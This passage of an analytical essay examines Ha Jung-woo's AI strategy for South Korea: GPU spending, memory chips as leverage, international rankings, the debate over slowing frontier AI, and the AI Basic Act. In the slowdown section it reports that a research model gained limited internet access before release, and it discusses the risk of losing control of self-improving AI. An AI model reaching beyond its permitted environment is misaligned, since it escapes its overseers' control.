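His company could gain from such a rule, but his reasoning is sound. Engineers learn to recover a huge cluster from failures by running one, and that knowledge stays in Korea only if they work there.

### Dependence on foreign chips

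At the prices assumed above, GPUs for 18.4 gigawatts would cost about $276 billion, roughly two thirds of the whole budget. Most of that would go to American chip designers, chiefly Nvidia. Asked in December 2025 about an Nvidia monopoly, Ha replied that Korea couldn't fully replace GPUs with its own chips in the short term. He compared having enough GPUs to having a ticket to the competition, and said Korea should buy them while developing its own AI accelerators, including NPUs (neural processing units), chips designed specifically to run AI models. He also denied that Korea was taking stock Nvidia couldn't sell to China, pointing to a two-year backlog of orders.

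By August 2026 he was calling for several GPU suppliers as well as more Korean NPUs. More suppliers would protect Korea from shortages and from Nvidia's prices, but would do little to protect it from a US export control, because Nvidia's main rivals are American too. Only the Korean chips address that risk. According to Ahn, Ha said on 8 September that their makers were growing quickly but needed to bring products to market faster. He had earlier supported making the government an early customer. That is a sensible way to start, since a chip used for one public service doesn't have to match Nvidia's chips at everything, but it won't replace millions of GPUs by 2029.

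### Memory and factory data as bargaining power

Ha responds to this dependence by saying that foreign companies need Korea too. Speaking on Jeju, he named memory chips and the data held by manufacturers as two strong bargaining advantages.

Korea's memory industry gives it real bargaining power. GPUs need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. Nvidia can't easily do without the two Korean suppliers. Ha quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "Singularity is Memory", and took this to show how much AI that surpasses people depends on memory. He told the Jogye Order that Korea should use its strength in memory as a lever for AI sovereignty.

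But Samsung and SK hynix, which hold this leverage, are private companies that want to sell as much memory as they can. If Seoul held back exports to get better terms on GPUs or models, it would hurt both companies and its own tax revenue, and give customers a reason to finance Micron's next factory. Quieter pressure is more plausible, such as long contracts that exchange a secure supply of memory for a secure supply of GPUs, giving each side a reason not to cut off the other. Such contracts would do little to bring data centres to Korea, however, because, as Ahn Jae-man pointed out, the memory makers earn their money wherever the data centres are.

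Factory data is a less certain source of bargaining power. Ha believes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, seeks partnerships with Korean manufacturers because of their industrial data. A record of how an experienced welder deals with a badly fitting plate is much harder to obtain than text from the internet. Ha conceded in the keynote that Korea has yet to digitise much of this knowledge, which is still in workers' heads. The workers may hesitate to teach a machine that could replace them. The finished data would belong to separate companies, and any of them could sell it to Nvidia without asking the government. Once a foreign partner has trained a model on it, Korea can't take the knowledge back. The data is therefore worth much more if Korean companies use it to build better robots themselves than as something to trade.

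### Who would buy the tokens, and is AI a bubble?

Ha's case for foreign demand depends on trust. In a December 2025 interview, reported by The Asia Business Daily in *Korea Aims for Standalone Global No. 3* (2025), he imagined a Chinese AI that scores 100 points and costs 100 won, and a Korean one that scores 90 and costs 110 to 120 won. He argued that some countries would still choose the Korean one because AI is tied to security and they want a predictable partner. In his example, they would pay 22% to 33% more per point. A defence ministry might accept that, but a shipyard with thin margins probably wouldn't, particularly if it could run an open Chinese model on its own servers.

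Demand for robot tokens is also mostly in the future, so Korea would be building for that market before it exists at scale. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found in October 2026 that AI use is still concentrated in knowledge industries such as information technology and finance. It expects AI use to spread to manufacturing, logistics and farming as physical AI improves.

Ha rejected the idea of an AI bubble in the same December interview, shortly after a sharp fall in the shares of Nvidia and other AI companies. He said that the investments were large, but that the companies' revenues and profits were unlike those of the dot-com era. He cited an analysis by Goldman Sachs and mentioned that Masayoshi Son, the chairman of SoftBank, saw no bubble either. Son is not a neutral source, because SoftBank has invested heavily in AI. Ha allowed for some adjustment and said the government must always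 have a Plan B. His Plan B was to connect AI to factories, robots and energy, and to invest jointly with partners such as the United Arab Emirates.

Sales have supported his view so far. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), although the company made an operating loss. The financing looks less healthy. The Bank of England called it "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026).

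The danger for Korea is that the data centres lose money even if AI proves useful. Investors in railways and fibre-optic cable lost fortunes even though people went on using both for decades, and GPUs lose their value much faster than tracks or cables. Ha's Plan B would help if factories and robots could use the spare computing power. But it would do little to spread the risk, because if AI investment fell, memory exports would fall and the new data centres would lose customers in the same year.

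### From third place to "irreplaceable"

Ha's explanation of the government's aim to make Korea one of the top three AI powers has changed over time. In December 2025 he ranked the United States first and China second, followed by a "third-place group" of Britain, France, South Korea, Canada and Singapore. The plan was for Korea to move from that group to undisputed third place. If this proved too hard, he said, Korea could form a "Top 3 Alliance" with other middle powers.

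On 30 August 2026, the day the president's office announced his return, Ha wrote on Facebook that he wanted to go beyond the top three. He wanted Korea to be an "irreplaceable" country in the global AI supply chain, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *하정우 "AI 3강 넘어 '대체불가 대한민국' 만들 것"*. He took the phrase from President Lee, who had used it on a visit to San Francisco. Ha listed Korea's memory chips, its factories, its experience in running a power system and its frontier AI, which he ranked in the world's top three. The next day he defined being a top-three power as having influence through key supply chains. He added that Korea could be an equal partner for developing countries that want their own AI sovereignty.

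Two months later Ha could point to an outside assessment, BCG's AI Maturity Matrix 2026, which placed South Korea in its highest category, the "AI Pioneers", with the United States, China, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Japan. Randall (2026), in *Financial services faces highest AI exposure of any sector, BCG finds*, counts nine pioneers but names the same seven. BCG compared more than 75 economies using 33 indicators of their exposure to AI, meaning how much it could affect their industries and jobs, and their readiness to benefit from it. Readiness covers ambition, skills, policy and regulation, investment, research and innovation, and the wider ecosystem.

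Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *한국 'AI 선도국' 진입…BCG "산업 성과로 연결할 때"* that BCG credited Korea with developing its own models and with large public investment in computing and the AI ecosystem. Being in BCG's group of leading AI countries doesn't show that Korea is third. Spending on GPUs is also an input, and Hwang Hyung-jun, who heads BCG Korea, said Korea now had to turn this foundation into industrial competitiveness and business results.

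In its 2024 edition, which covered 73 economies, BCG named only five pioneers, the same as in 2026 except for Korea and Japan. Some of Korea's rise since then may come from a change in BCG's criteria. Jang (2026) reports in *하정우 "韓 AI 선도국 진입, 독자 모델·인프라 투자 결실…이제 진짜 승부"* that BCG added indicators for computing, home-grown models and regulation for 2026. The Korean government has concentrated its money on the first two.

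Ha read the result as international recognition for the national foundation model project, the expansion of GPU computing and investment in the ecosystem. This goes a little further than BCG's stated reasons, in which it praised Korean model development in general. He also wrote that joining the group was not the end and that "the real contest" was only starting, which is close to what Hwang said.

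Tortoise Media, a British outlet that ranks countries individually, placed Korea fifth in the index Ha cited in December 2025, two places short of the original aim of third. Ha said Korea had climbed from seventh to sixth to fifth in global rankings.

Being "irreplaceable" is a much easier standard to meet. Samsung and SK hynix made Korea very hard to replace before the government bought its first GPU, so Ha could declare success even if the data centres stood half empty and nobody abroad used a Korean model. Ha himself suggested better tests in December 2025, when he said it would matter more and more how much AI adds to GDP and how widely other countries use Korean AI technology and infrastructure.

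## AI risk, public trust and the dispute over slowing development

Ha's plans for Korean models and data centres assume that the country has to move faster. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies Korea is chasing, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it he asked the industry to slow down to give safety measures time to catch up with the technology. Ahn reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then agreed with the general direction.

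Electronic Times gave two reasons for the change of mood. AI agents now take actions in the world, so their mistakes do more damage than a chatbot's. AI systems may also soon improve themselves, and people could then lose the ability to understand and control them.

Bae, the science minister, answered on 16 September that Korea "cannot afford" to slow down. He wrote that a leader pacing itself is in a completely different position from a country still catching up. He called his alternative "speed responsibility" (속도책임), meaning that Korea should accelerate research and industrial use while fitting working brakes.

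### The seminar of 1 October

The National AI Strategy Council took up Bae's phrase two weeks later at a seminar on the slowdown. About 70 people attended, according to Kim Dong-won. Lee Won-tae, who chairs the council's special committee on security, said Korea had to quickly acquire frontier AI and the means to control it at the same time.

Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, opposed slowing down most strongly. He said AI was moving beyond superintelligence to systems that evolve by themselves, and that a Korean slowdown would make the gap with the big foreign companies permanent. iNews24 quotes him as saying that Korea should first reach self-evolving technology and only then consider slowing down, in line with global trends. In Kim Dong-won's milder account, Kim Sung-hoon wanted the technology and the safeguards together. Upstage is one of the three teams left in the national foundation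 model project, so a slowdown would hurt its business.

If iNews24 reported the order correctly, the proposal has a serious flaw. Korea would start to consider slowing AI development at the self-improvement stage, when people might lose control and attempts to slow it might no longer work.

Existing legal rules classify AI by its use or by the computing power used to train it. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued that neither approach suits frontier models, which can do many things and develop abilities that are hard to predict. Lee Han-ul, a vice president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, wanted Korea to cooperate internationally but also be able to evaluate and control models without foreign help. His company could gain business from such a policy, but the recommendation makes sense whether Korea speeds up or slows down AI development.

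### How far Ha's own words go

Two headlines made Ha and the council sound firmer than Ha was. The iNews24 headline put slowing down second among his priorities, and the Electronic Times headline said the council had declared there would be no slowdown. Neither phrase appears in Ha's quoted remarks.

He said safe frontier AI capability was "not a choice but a necessity" if Korea was to become a top-three power and an irreplaceable part of the supply chain. He acknowledged that AI had become more dangerous, but said the important thing was to find a way to become a leading country. He promised that the council would help balance catching up quickly with taking security measures in advance.

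The headlines are therefore a fair guess at Ha's priorities, since he mentions the danger in a subordinate clause and puts national strength in the main one. But he didn't reject a slowdown, and he didn't say that Korea should catch up first and deal with safety afterwards. That was Kim Sung-hoon's position. Ha didn't define "safe" either. He didn't say what test a Korean model would have to pass or what result would make a developer stop.

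### Would catching up make Korea safer?

Catching up would help against some dangers. A Korean model that hacks as well as the best foreign ones could find security flaws in Korean banks and power stations before attackers do, and no foreign government could cut off access to it. Engineers who have trained a powerful model also understand better how to test one.

A Korean frontier model would not stop an American or Chinese company from losing control of its own model, and a bad enough accident would harm Koreans wherever it happened. Building one would also make Korea another place where such an accident could start. Safety researchers don't need a domestic frontier model either, because they can already study strong open models.

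Others in Korea would leave research unrestricted but restrain products. Park Ji-hwan, head of the company ThinkforBL, compared AI to a car that can do 200 km/h but has to obey a limit of 80 or 100 on the road. Yoo Chang-dong of the research university KAIST also wanted safety checks before release, because he thought nobody could hold back research inside companies. Kim Dong-won (2026) reported both views in *"200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까*.

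This is a sensible approach to services. SK Telecom, for example, is building an agent for AI for Everyone that can book hospital appointments, and is working out which tasks should need the user's approval. But unlike a car on a test track, an AI model can act outside its test environment before release. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. A check before release would have come too late to prevent that incident.

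Opponents of a slowdown have a stronger case when they warn against Korea slowing down alone. Korea's best models are well behind the frontier, so delaying them wouldn't delay the most dangerous systems. Even a leading company has little effect if it slows down by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its December response that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

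### The case for slowing down

Supporters of a slowdown can accept all of this, because they want the leading countries to slow down together and don't need Korea to stop on its own. A joint slowdown would reduce the risk Korea faces from other countries' models and give it more time to catch up. On Bae's own reasoning, Seoul could keep building while pressing Washington and Beijing to slow down.

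They can also point out that every country has someone ahead of it or close behind. If followers won't slow down until they catch up, and leaders won't because followers are gaining on them, nobody ever will. Shin Jeong-gyu, who runs the AI infrastructure company Lablup, told Kim Dong-won that developers now widely see the danger but "nobody" will slow down, and that one major accident will happen despite all the precautions. He could only hope that it wouldn't be fatal.

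Korea also has more influence over the global pace of AI development than one would expect from its models, because AI chips depend on Korean memory. An international agreement to limit the growth of computing power would be much easier to enforce with the Korean government's help. Ha could use the bargaining power he sees in memory to ask for safety commitments. Korea therefore has options besides racing or dropping out, although Samsung and SK hynix would strongly object to selling less and an agreement would still need China.

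### Ha on loss of control

In his quoted remarks at the seminar, Ha spoke of greater risk in general and didn't directly address the fear that prompted the event. At his August press conference he described hacking as the danger, and the reports of his July lecture to Buddhist staff concern responsibility and proper use. *AI War 2.0* claims that a country with sole possession of artificial general intelligence would outweigh a nuclear power, which assumes that the country could control it.

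Ha is familiar with the risk of losing control of AI. In *NAVER's approach to AI safety*, Naver (August 2024) described the Future AI Center, which Ha headed, as dedicated to safety research and listed loss of control among three kinds of risk. Naver (June 2024) had defined that risk in its *AI Safety Framework* as "severe disempowerment of the human species". The company planned to assess its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their performance, roughly measured by training compute, rose sixfold. Ha's centre would bring teams together to discuss the risks, a working group would choose which ones to send to the board, and the board would decide.

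These are the company's words, not Ha's, though he praised its "specific and realistic safety policies" in a Naver press release of December 2024. The framework sets a timetable for checking whether control is being lost but doesn't say what finding would halt development. It is still more specific than anything Ha said in October. The council could start by asking the three teams in the national project for regular assessments of this kind.

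### Hacking and vulnerability reporting

Ha is much more concrete about cyber risk. In August he said AI's direct connection with national security had become more important since Mythos, the Anthropic model that found a software flaw people had missed for 27 years. He sees this as another reason to build a Korean frontier model.

The council's own response is more modest. According to Choi and Ahn, it is piloting a permanent system that uses AI to help find, report and fix vulnerabilities, and wants to make it a formal scheme. The system combines two established practices. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out how outside researchers may probe an organisation's systems and where they should report what they find. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers keep a flaw private until the owner has had time to repair it.

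This scheme is probably the most useful safety measure Ha has to show, and it doesn't depend on Korea catching up, because researchers can use whichever model they have. Fixing the flaws they find will be harder. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) that Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws showed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. If the Korean scheme brings in reports at a similar rate, small companies and local governments will need engineers to make repairs more than a form for reporting flaws.

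### The Jogye lecture and the claim about trust

Ha gave his fullest published account of AI ethics on 21 July 2026, in the lecture to the Jogye Order where he also discussed data centres. He said that people should design and use generative AI to relieve suffering, as compassion does. He then applied three Buddhist ideas, which The Asia Business Daily summarised:

- Dependent arising (연기): an AI's output has no single cause and comes from the data, the design and the user's input together.
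- Impermanence (무상): AI changes quickly, so people have to keep updating and checking its output.
- Karma: people bear responsibility for the data they choose, the design and the results of use.

The first and third ideas are in tension. If an outcome has many causes, each company involved can blame another, but a patient harmed by a wrong answer needs to know which one has to pay. Ha also said that what data AI learns from and how people use it matter more than whether AI is good or evil. That view covers a biased chatbot or a fraudster using AI, but it fits less well with the worry behind the slowdown debate, which is that careful, well-intentioned developers could still build a system that does something nobody wanted.

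Ha also sees a commercial benefit in ethics, because he expects some countries to choose Korean AI over Chinese AI for its trustworthiness. In the introduction to its December 2025 interview with him, the Asia Business Daily attributed a bolder claim to the government, not to Ha, that Korea could compete with China "even in terms of security and trust" if it first secured third place. Ha's own answer was that middle powers are looking for a predictable partner, and he didn't make that conditional on Korea's rank.

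His version is more plausible, since buyers care more about how a supplier behaves than where it ranks. But it is hard to reconcile with his advice to use memory chips as leverage, because a country that threatens to withhold one product to get better terms gives customers reason to worry about the others it supplies.

Trust also needs evidence, which safety evaluators have to produce. A ZDNet Korea headline of 28 September put the country's safety-evaluation staff at just six people. Korea could probably multiply that number for less than the cost of a few hundred GPUs. The evaluators would need independence as well as money, because foreign buyers will give less weight to a certificate from a government that is also promoting the product.

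### From narrower laws to the AI Basic Act

In August 2024, when he advised parliament to pass narrower laws instead of one comprehensive act, Ha was still at Naver and Korea had no general AI law. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act that December, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry. Its main obligations fall into three groups:

- Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated content.
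- Providers of high-impact AI, in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending, must manage risks, explain results where possible, protect users and keep a human in charge.
- Developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and monitor for accidents.

The government set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model that used 500 billion parameters for every token and trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 3 × 10²⁵, less than a third of the threshold. A Korean model could therefore become quite powerful without triggering the third set of duties, which supports Choi Dae-seon's complaint. Compute is also a poor guide to the abilities of a model that needed little of it, for instance because it was trained on a stronger model's answers.

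On 6 November 2026 Ha proposed making the Act the centre of all AI legislation. At his first full council meeting he said that ministries would follow a common direction when they wrote or amended their own laws, so that companies could predict the rules and citizens could feel safe. The council adopted a legislative framework for this, Electronic Times reported. Ha counted 477 AI bills in the current Assembly, or about 16 a month, more than four times the previous Assembly's rate.

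His apparent reversal answers a different question. In 2024 he was advising parliament on whether to spend its time on a general law. By 2026 the law existed, and with 16 new bills a month the danger was that they would contradict it and one another. His framework also leaves room for the narrower laws he preferred, provided they fit together. He had reason to fear a broad law when he was a company researcher, but as vice chair of a coordinating council he needs a shared framework to work from. The clearest shift is that he now wants laws to reassure the public as well as promote the industry and educate users, which were his aims in 2024.

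The framework has two weaknesses. It guides ministries, but members of parliament introduce most Korean bills and can ignore it. And if the Act's categories don't cover the risks of frontier models, laws based on those categories may not cover them either. Ha has some ways to correct this. In August he told iNews24 that the council can influence ministries through the government's performance reviews and its opinions on AI budgets. He could use both to reward work on safety as well as speed.

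### Citizens, workers and the gains from AI

Civil-society critics object that the policy favours speed and leaves out citizens and workers. The October seminar partly supports them. Its speakers and panellists came from companies, a university, the council and the state's AI Safety Institute, and Kim Dong-won's list of the organisations attending includes ministries and public research bodies but no trade union or civic group. According to Kim Dong-won, Ha told the council in November that Korea's greatest advantage was its "one team". That team consists only of the government and the private sector, so it also leaves out unions and civic groups.

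Ha's reply is that the benefits of AI growth must not go only to "a few companies or particular classes", as he said in his inaugural address (Ahn, 2026, *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*). In December 2025 he had described an "AI-based society" in which everyone could use AI as a basic right and the technology would be built into welfare, education, healthcare and disaster safety. AI for Everyone is the main programme for this.

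Access to a free assistant is useful, but it doesn't give people a share of the profits or a say in policy. The profits have been narrowly shared so far. Experts who met in May 2026 to review the government's first year judged its AI policy effective overall, but wanted growth to spread beyond large companies and memory chips (Park, 2026, *중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야*).

At the August press conference, Ha suggested licences and revenue sharing so that writers and other copyright holders would benefit when AI companies use their work. Asked in the same question about the unwritten skills of factory workers, he said that experienced staff were ageing and that the state should help smaller companies preserve and use these workers' knowledge, but he didn't mention paying the workers for it. A welder whose technique trains a robot has at least as good a claim to a share of the revenue as a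 novelist whose book trains a chatbot. Extending revenue sharing to factory workers would give the critics a more convincing answer than another free service.
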